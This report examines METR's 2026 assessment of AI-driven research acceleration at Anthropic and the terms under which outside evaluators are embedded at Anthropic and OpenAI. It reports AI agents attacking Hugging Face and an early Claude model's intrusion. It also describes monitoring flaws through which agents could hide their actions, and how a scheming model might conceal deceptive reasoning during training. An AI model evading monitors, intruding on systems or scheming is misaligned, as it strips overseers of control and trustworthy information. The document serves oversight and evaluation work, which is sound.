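In May, METR objected that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up short of full automation. The August Risk Report addressed that possibility. Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for automated research but with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. In the public version,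 the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The version that METR read put the estimate much closer to the factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. The company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

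An invented example shows how much the public wording left out. If the central estimate was 1.95 and the error was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true value was above 2 would be 43%. If Anthropic lowered the estimate to 1.8 because it suspected that 1.95 was too high, the chance would still be about 25%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" correctly describes the likelier outcome in both cases, but few readers would guess from it that the chance of being above 2 was at least one in four, and an alert threshold is meant to draw attention to chances of that size.

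METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The word "plausibly" in Anthropic's policy makes the omission more serious. If a plausible doubling meets the threshold, Anthropic came very close to conceding in private that it had reached it. The company could reasonably answer that a doubling "overall" might include the effects of hiring and other causes, whereas the threshold concerns automated research. But readers of the public version could not have known that the question was so close.

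Other evidence from the summer suggested a speed-up but was hard to convert into a rate of progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, put this figure into several economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before, which may not be true of code written by AI. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he was right, doubling researchers' output need not double the pace at which models improve, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

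### Anthropic's later estimates

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times at the time. That lower bound does not rule out a much larger speed-up.

Anthropic had a good reason to ask whether an acceleration was sustained. Claude Mythos Preview had scored far above the company's trend in April, and one exceptional model can make a lasting change in pace look much larger than it is. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, compares two ways of dividing Anthropic's models into an earlier and a later period.

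| Start of the later period | Earlier growth | Later growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.28 |

The earlier rate is almost the same in both rows. The later rate more than doubles because the second calculation covers only two months, in which one model made most of the gain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic also attributed that gain to human work. Even a ratio of 4.28 would therefore not have shown that AI was speeding up research.

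The Claude Haiku 5.5 system card based its estimate of about 1.7 on a comparison of recent growth in AECI scores with the earlier rate, and left out the newest unreleased models.

"Not yet by a factor of 2", "at least 1.5" and "about 1.7" do not all refer to the same quantity. Anthropic's threshold statements in August and September concerned the effect of AI on research. The Haiku figure measured acceleration from all causes, including hiring, so it could not by itself show whether the company had reached its threshold.

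### What METR could see

Anthropic and METR began arranging the assessment earlier in the year, and METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is about 28 weeks of one person's work. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

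Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and records of how much its agents had spent on them. It also showed METR how its algorithms, training methods and use of compute had improved over time. Other records covered headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and which staff had contributed to particular advances. These records let METR investigate the causes of the acceleration as well as its size. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

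For each model, METR learned the date most Anthropic employees gained access. These dates put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

METR's access still had limits. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a small number of cases. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could check how Anthropic reasoned from its scores but not rerun the tests behind them.

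METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, analysed it and commented on METR's work. METR believed nobody at the company knew more about measuring research acceleration than these two. Close collaboration helps outsiders avoid simple misunderstandings, but it also gives the developer's staff many chances to influence how the outsiders interpret the evidence. METR's criticism of the August report is some evidence that it still judged independently.

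### How fast Anthropic was progressing

Most of the METR staff who worked on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team members disagreed among themselves, and said they would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

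The main public evidence is an analysis of AECI scores.

| METR's analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

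A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at its earlier rate in a single year. A developer that kept projecting from the old rate after October 2025 would, a year later, have underestimated progress by almost eleven months' worth at that rate.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models or the assumptions METR used to combine many benchmarks into one score. One of these assumptions is about how task difficulty is distributed. If a benchmark has few hard tasks, for example, a small rise near the top of its score can represent a large or modest rise in ability, depending on how much harder the remaining tasks are. Changing this assumption moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The interval therefore makes the benchmark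 evidence look more precise than it is, especially at the lower end.

#### The effect of unreleased models

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

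These models changed the likely explanation as well as the number. With public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos had produced a single jump and that progress had then continued at its old rate. For example, an index might have been rising by 1 point a month. If a new model is 12 points higher six months after a suspected change, instead of 6, a doubled pace and a single jump of 6 points would explain the result equally well. Later models help separate the two, because after a year the total gain would be 24 points if the pace had doubled and 18 if there had been one jump.

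METR found that data from the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Outsiders who could see only released models had reasonable grounds to doubt this, and they could not have obtained the unreleased models' scores from public data.

#### Why the estimate could be wrong

When METR included all developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the gap but did not establish which was right. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison less informative. The first explanation is a reason to lower the estimate for Anthropic, but the second mostly is not.

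METR gave other reasons why the estimate might be too high. The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve faster at these than at open-ended research. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so some of the apparent acceleration could be a return to a normal pace.

The estimate may also be too low. Some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen further, and gains on AECI had sometimes understated gains in real use. The estimate is an average since October 2025, so it would also understate the pace in October 2026 if the pace was still increasing then.

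METR had not expected a large acceleration, because AI progress depends heavily on growing amounts of compute and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. It thought that doubling the pace would probably require a remarkable increase in something other than compute. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Judging by the internal data, these outside forecasts were too low, at least for Anthropic. METR's report of a doubled pace is more believable because METR had expected to find less.

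### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Compute growth contributed to progress both before and during the speed-up, so it could not explain the change.

Several causes other than AI could also have contributed to the acceleration. One Anthropic employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since then. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

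To compare this with the threshold, a reader has to separate AI's effect from everything else. Let *A* be the total pace relative to the old one, and *s* the share of the increase due to AI. Without the increase due to AI, the pace would be 1 + (1 − *s*)(*A* − 1). AI has therefore multiplied the pace by

*A* / (1 + (1 − *s*)(*A* − 1))

With a total pace of 2 and a share of 80%, the pace without AI's help would be 1.2, so AI has multiplied the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.67. The table repeats this calculation for other values. The shares of 60% and 100% are included only to show how sensitive the result is to the share.

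| Total pace | AI's effect at a 60% share | At an 80% share | At a 100% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times | 3 times |

At an 80% share, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace before AI alone accounted for a doubling. That is well above METR's central figure but within the range METR would not have found surprising.

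The answer also depends on how AI's effect is defined. Adding AI's share of the increase to the old pace gives 1.8 instead of 1.67, and a total pace of 2.25 would then be enough. Anthropic's researchers were also already using AI in the earlier period. If AI had made research 10% faster then, its full effect in October 2026 would be about 1.83 instead of 1.67.

METR's central figures therefore put AI's effect somewhat below a doubling, but its uncertainty range easily extends above that. A total pace of 2 would not prove that a developer had reached the threshold, because other causes contribute to the pace, and an 80% share would not prove that it was still below the threshold, because that share is a guess.

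#### The staff polls

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said in October that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into answering and, according to Infobae, METR also noted that an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. A researcher may set up an experiment twelve times as fast but still wait just as long for the training run.

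Both figures could be true. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes on work that AI speeds up, and the other half on waiting for computers. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, the whole process takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its original time, which is an overall speed-up of 1.85 times. At the earlier poll figure of 6 times, the overall speed-up would have been 1.71 times. Doubling the reported productivity therefore adds only about 8% to the pace in this example.

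Faster work can also change which experiments people attempt. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments when each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more of them with AI. Some of those extra experiments will lead to better models and others will lead nowhere. Both count as productivity in a poll, but a capability index should reflect only the improvements that reach a model.

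The interviews were more useful for showing how AI was helping. Staff said that it mainly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were early signs of autonomous work in some parts of training. The way AI helps matters for the safety margin, as does the pace of research. When research still depends on people, they limit how fast it can go and have more chances to notice when a model does something wrong.

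METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop capabilities advancing over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or the compute needed for training and experiments. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

### Had the July models already crossed the threshold?

METR published its assessment on 5 November together with its review of the automated-research section of the August Risk Report. The review covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the date the August report applied to. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

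These findings are compatible because an alert should come before the danger. AI could be doubling the pace of research while people still make the most important contributions and the models still lack the abilities or tendencies needed to cause a catastrophe. But a company that has crossed an alert threshold should expect to reach more dangerous levels sooner than it had planned, even if its current models are safe enough.

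METR's finding about July also depends on more than its October estimate. METR thought AI's share of the acceleration had grown over time, so the October figures alone would imply a smaller effect in July. METR had also read Anthropic's private estimate of nearly 2, along with other internal data. Because the threshold requires only a plausible doubling, that estimate may be the most informative evidence available to the public.

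METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the formal review. According to Mowshowitz, she wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy. She wrote this in November, when Anthropic had stronger models than in July, so it doesn't contradict METR's more cautious conclusion about the earlier models.

METR's outside check corrected Anthropic's public account more than its private estimate. METR's figure of about 2 was very close to that estimate, and it confirmed the rating of "low". But METR couldn't determine whether AI alone had doubled the pace of research, so the distance to the threshold remained uncertain even though Anthropic and METR had similar data and broadly agreed about the total acceleration.

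METR also published its results late, when the July models were almost four months old and Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. If progress had doubled in speed, those four months would have brought as much progress as nearly eight months at the old rate. METR separately assessed the October pace, which reduced this problem, but its verdict on catastrophic risk applied only to the July models and does not show that the newer ones were equally safe.

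### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still state its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers can examine the AECI estimate and its weaknesses, but they cannot see most of the evidence that led METR from a benchmark range of 1.1 to 2.9 to a judgement of about 2. They also cannot easily reconcile METR's conclusions with evidence from other companies. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are but cannot evaluate the missing evidence.

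Mowshowitz infers that METR could share only part of its argument publicly and that the full case is stronger. That inference calls for some caution, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An outsider who read it might become more confident that progress had doubled, or might find the question even harder than it looked.

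Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

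This argument is strong for hiding technical methods but weaker for hiding estimates of the pace, and KSL reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. A more precise figure might give competitors some clues, but far fewer than an account of how Anthropic achieved it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how people saw the results, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. METR's account contains no evidence that this influenced the redactions, but readers have little means of checking.

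### Anthropic's response in November

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also summarised METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

He did not say whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold on which its Responsible Scaling Policy depends, though by the day METR published, the company had accepted much of the evidence about acceleration. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy, and announce new steps to strengthen safety and security.

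On 20 November, METR added evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's internal records. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models and found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Such tests help check the scores a developer supplies, but they cannot show how much faster a particular company's research has become. They also miss unreleased models, which had made an important difference to the estimate for Anthropic.

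Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training, the main stage of training a new model, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay is therefore not evidence of a new safety failure. It also does not show that Anthropic considered its research threshold crossed, because version 3.0 of its policy had already dropped the implied promise to pause. A delay can give evaluators time to test existing models and staff time to improve safeguards. The safety margin can still shrink during the delay, since post-training and better tools can make existing models more capable.

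## How often outsiders should check, and with what access

METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models came almost four months after the date it applied to. Outsiders can shorten such delays by scheduling more frequent checks, checking whenever something important changes, or working inside the company continuously. These approaches help little unless the company also gives outsiders access to the right evidence.

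### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous presence

A fixed schedule is easy to plan and enforce, because anyone can see whether a check took place on time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) compare several timetables in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written for GovAI. They note that regular checks let evaluators compare results over time and confirm that a company has fixed earlier weaknesses. But the company knows when the evaluators are coming, and can tidy its records or brief its staff beforehand.

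Scheduled checks can also miss temporary failures. Suppose a software change leaves some of a developer's AI agents unmonitored for six weeks, until someone happens to fix the problem. If the failure starts at a random time, a brief inspection every three months has a 46% chance of catching it in progress, while a yearly inspection has a 12% chance. Good logs improve the odds of detection because inspectors can also find failures that have already ended.

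Evaluators may also run out of time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. They needed six, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits. They still could not query the model involved, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Unannounced visits make it harder for a company to prepare. Nuclear safeguards and food hygiene inspectors use them. But an AI evaluator may need vetting, a company laptop and an escort before starting work, which makes surprise visits hard to arrange.

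Using specific events to trigger checks lets scarce evaluators focus on times when risk has probably changed. In an early account of its approach, UK AISI suggested testing when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer adds tools or fine-tuning, and when outside research makes it easier to draw out a model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues also propose checks after changes to monitoring, after serious incidents, and when there is evidence that a safeguard has failed.

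Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so evaluators depend on its staff to notice and report them. Anthropic took seven months to discover the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so even if every intrusion required an outside review, that review could not have begun until August. Evaluators could also face more incidents than they can investigate. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

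Evaluators who stay inside a company can investigate changes as they happen and don't have to relearn its systems for each evaluation. They can also test whether a fix works. American regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and permanent teams at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

Continuous presence takes more staff time than an occasional visit, but not necessarily more than a visit by a large team. One of OpenAI's new outside evaluators is sending six people for four months. If they all work full-time, that is 24 person-months, enough to keep two people there for a year. The team of six can examine more at once, but two people there all year would see what changed in the other eight months.

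Resident evaluators still miss whatever the company keeps from them, and may come to share its staff's assumptions. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think AI is changing fast enough to justify continuous assessment, with closer investigations after serious incidents or major changes. They would accept periodic and event-triggered reviews only where continuous assessment is not yet feasible. Continuous assessment seems right for monitoring and permissions, which can change in a day, but a company's written procedures probably don't need it.

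### Looking inside the training run

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

A scheming model could escape detection if it chose carefully when to misbehave and evaluators could not understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. But it might not have both advantages throughout training. Halfway through, for example, it might reason openly about deceiving the system that grades its work, and further training might remove that reasoning without removing the aim to deceive. An evaluator who tested the halfway version would see evidence of that aim that the finished model no longer shows.

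Apollo proposes that companies open their training runs to evaluators in stages. Evaluators would first test intermediate checkpoints. They would then inspect training data, including the tasks a model practised on and the behaviour that earned rewards. Finally, they would review a log of the developer's decisions during the run. Apollo worries that a developer who repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking examples could teach it to hide the problem, even if every correction seemed sensible at the time.

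Evaluators can do this work while training continues, so it need not delay a release, but it exposes trade secrets. Apollo thinks companies can protect training data fairly well by keeping it on their own computers, because most of its value comes from its volume. An algorithmic idea that fits in a sentence is harder to protect, because an evaluator who learns it will remember it. A pilot could reduce the risk by using an old training run, or only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints.

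Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming would be much easier to detect during training, and there is no confirmed real case to try the method on. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading companies to allow them. Still, testing a few intermediate checkpoints is a small burden compared with discovering later that the evidence has disappeared.

Apollo Research (2026) cites evaluation awareness as another reason for deeper access. Training data and records of internal use give evaluators evidence from outside staged tests.

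Apollo also wants evaluators to verify specific claims about a model. A developer's general statement that risk is low is hard to refute, but evaluators know what to look for when a claim is precise. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lists four claims. The right-hand column gives an example of evidence that would count against each.

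| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions | Training tasks that rewarded a model for evading oversight |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | A test in which the model sabotages its assigned work |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's records |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | An act of sabotage that monitors could not have recognised from the model's reasoning |

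Clean results are weaker evidence than a clear counterexample. If evaluators inspect 300 randomly chosen training tasks and find no faulty ones, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the tasks are faulty. In a run with 100,000 tasks, up to about 1,000 could still be faulty.

### What GovAI and the evaluators ask for

GovAI's recommendations concern the risks from AI that developers use internally. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to examine, at a minimum, how well a company monitors its AI agents, whether those agents can get around their restrictions, and whether its models remain aligned from training through use.

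METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic shows why the first area needs inside access. METR found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and cause the monitoring software to ignore it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. It also found a bug that left some helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours.

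GovAI's minimum does not directly cover how much AI is speeding up research, although this was the subject of METR's most informative study of Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* does cover it, along with alignment and whether internal agents could get away with serious harm.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment research. A company that refuses a request should explain why. Evaluators should publish detailed reports at least every quarter and decide the conclusions themselves. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings it simply dislikes, and evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions.

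The paper also recommends that evaluators report serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the problem is especially serious or the company does not resolve it. As the system matures, they could go to a government body if those routes fail. METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot describes no such procedure. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but METR would have had no agreed next step if the company had refused to act.

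More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter with similar demands, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on what they find.
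- Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, findings, access and terms in public and speak freely to the company's board. Companies have limited time and limited grounds for redactions.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that will survive such findings.
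- Evaluators have access equal to that of senior staff who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees.

Some signatories work for organisations that carry out evaluations, including METR and Transluce, so they stand to gain from wider access. They also know from experience which restrictions hinder evaluations.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to host outside evaluators permanently and give them desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk-assessment teams. Under his terms, Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

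Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work and Anthropic will pay for it directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They have run a joint business group since December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition on commercial ties.

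METR also has employee-like access to Anthropic but takes no payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text. The assessment covered the model's ability to speed up AI research but not its alignment.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks and has tested models without their usual refusals. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funding. It acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

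### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI tried a limited arrangement with METR and Redwood Research between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. They found a flaw that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

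OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal where it had done so. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the exercise, so the findings apply to the system as it stood on 21 July.

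On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo's team of six will spend four months investigating the claims about subversion. OpenAI will provide selected released and unreleased models, intermediate checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and records of how it intervened in training. The Russian technology site The Geek reports that OpenAI may withhold some information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons.

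Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how these removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

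METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. METR can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire's help may be valuable, but it provides less independent scrutiny than a report written mainly for outsiders.

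#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the November terms fall far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

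OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

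The critics are right about the promise, because employees can normally talk to colleagues without a list of approved names. OpenAI's reply gives reasons for starting with narrower access, but doesn't show that this access is employee-like. Mowshowitz notes that the company linked the programme to its commitments under September's White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

Slack access has drawbacks, because work messages mix safety matters with personal information and commercial plans. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but still recommend including internal communication channels. Without them, evaluators can't easily discover that staff are worried about a problem nobody has written up. Even so, the November agreements allow much deeper checks than a brief test of a finished model, especially by letting METR search a current training run.

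### Threats to independence

An evaluator paid by a developer may soften its findings to win more work. The open letter forbids payments that depend on results, but a company can still choose not to renew a contract after an unwelcome report. METR avoids this by taking no payment, but it still depends on companies for access, which they could withdraw just as easily. An agreement that guarantees access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator finds, would reduce both problems.

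Other business ties are harder to manage. If Accenture criticised Anthropic severely, it could damage a joint venture that is worth more to Accenture than the evaluation. Separate teams might help, but ending the commercial relationship or choosing another evaluator would be more convincing. Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have declined because it thought it could do more good independently. That suggests Goodfire values its independence, though evaluating a possible buyer is still awkward.

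Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Apollo Research doesn't let staff evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest. Banning everyone with past connections to AI developers would exclude many of the few people qualified to do the work.

Companies' control over publication varies widely, even when the evaluator is the same. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Four developers, including OpenAI, gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring approval of the published text. That report omitted some supporting context and did not mark every cut. Companies have good reasons to protect security details and trade secrets, but the Frontier Risk Report shows that they can do so without approving the whole report.

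The shortage of evaluators makes all of these problems worse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the field of third-party assessors as relatively young. METR has tested models or safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect the public's view of both. Standard contracts would help new evaluators spend less time negotiating access.

Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may also come to like its staff or hope for a job there. Banking regulators address the second problem by barring some senior examiners, for one year, from working for a bank they supervised. Rotating evaluators reduces familiarity with the staff, but new evaluators know less about the company's systems. Because so few people are qualified, it may be better to keep the same evaluators and have colleagues outside the company review their findings.

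Companies also worry about working closely with evaluators, who could take secrets to competitors. A waiting period before evaluators can join a rival helps with this too, and in some cases would leave them less free to change jobs than the company's own employees.

### What companies have to do

The embedded programmes are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies promised to use outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore narrow or end their evaluators' access, subject to any contracts they have signed.

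Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research, and if the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases.

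When a review is required, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must receive a version of the report with almost no redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must protect confidential information, but can otherwise publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them. These terms are strong, but they apply only after Anthropic decides that a model has crossed the threshold. It had not decided that in August, though METR later judged that the July models had plausibly crossed it. An outside finding like METR's would be a better trigger, because Anthropic could not avoid review by disagreeing with it.

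Governments have begun to add their own requirements. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal AI use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the developers can write these assessments themselves. Signatories to the EU's code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.

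An annual audit leaves a long time for models to change. The table uses METR's three doubling times to show how much a model's time horizon would grow between checks.

| Time between checks | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |

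At the fastest rate, a developer whose best model had a 4-hour horizon at one audit would have a model with a 69-hour horizon by the next. Its best model would have passed the 32-hour alarm threshold from the earlier example about three months before the auditors returned. With quarterly checks, the horizon would double only once between audits, so GovAI's minimum seems reasonable but not especially cautious.

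The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Illinois law, because its auditors will check whether companies comply with the rules, and compliance need not change as fast as capability. But the companies write the frameworks and can change them quickly. Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an annual auditor would have to establish which rules applied at each point in the year. Auditors can do that from good records, but they cannot test a model or safeguard that the company has since replaced unless it kept a copy.
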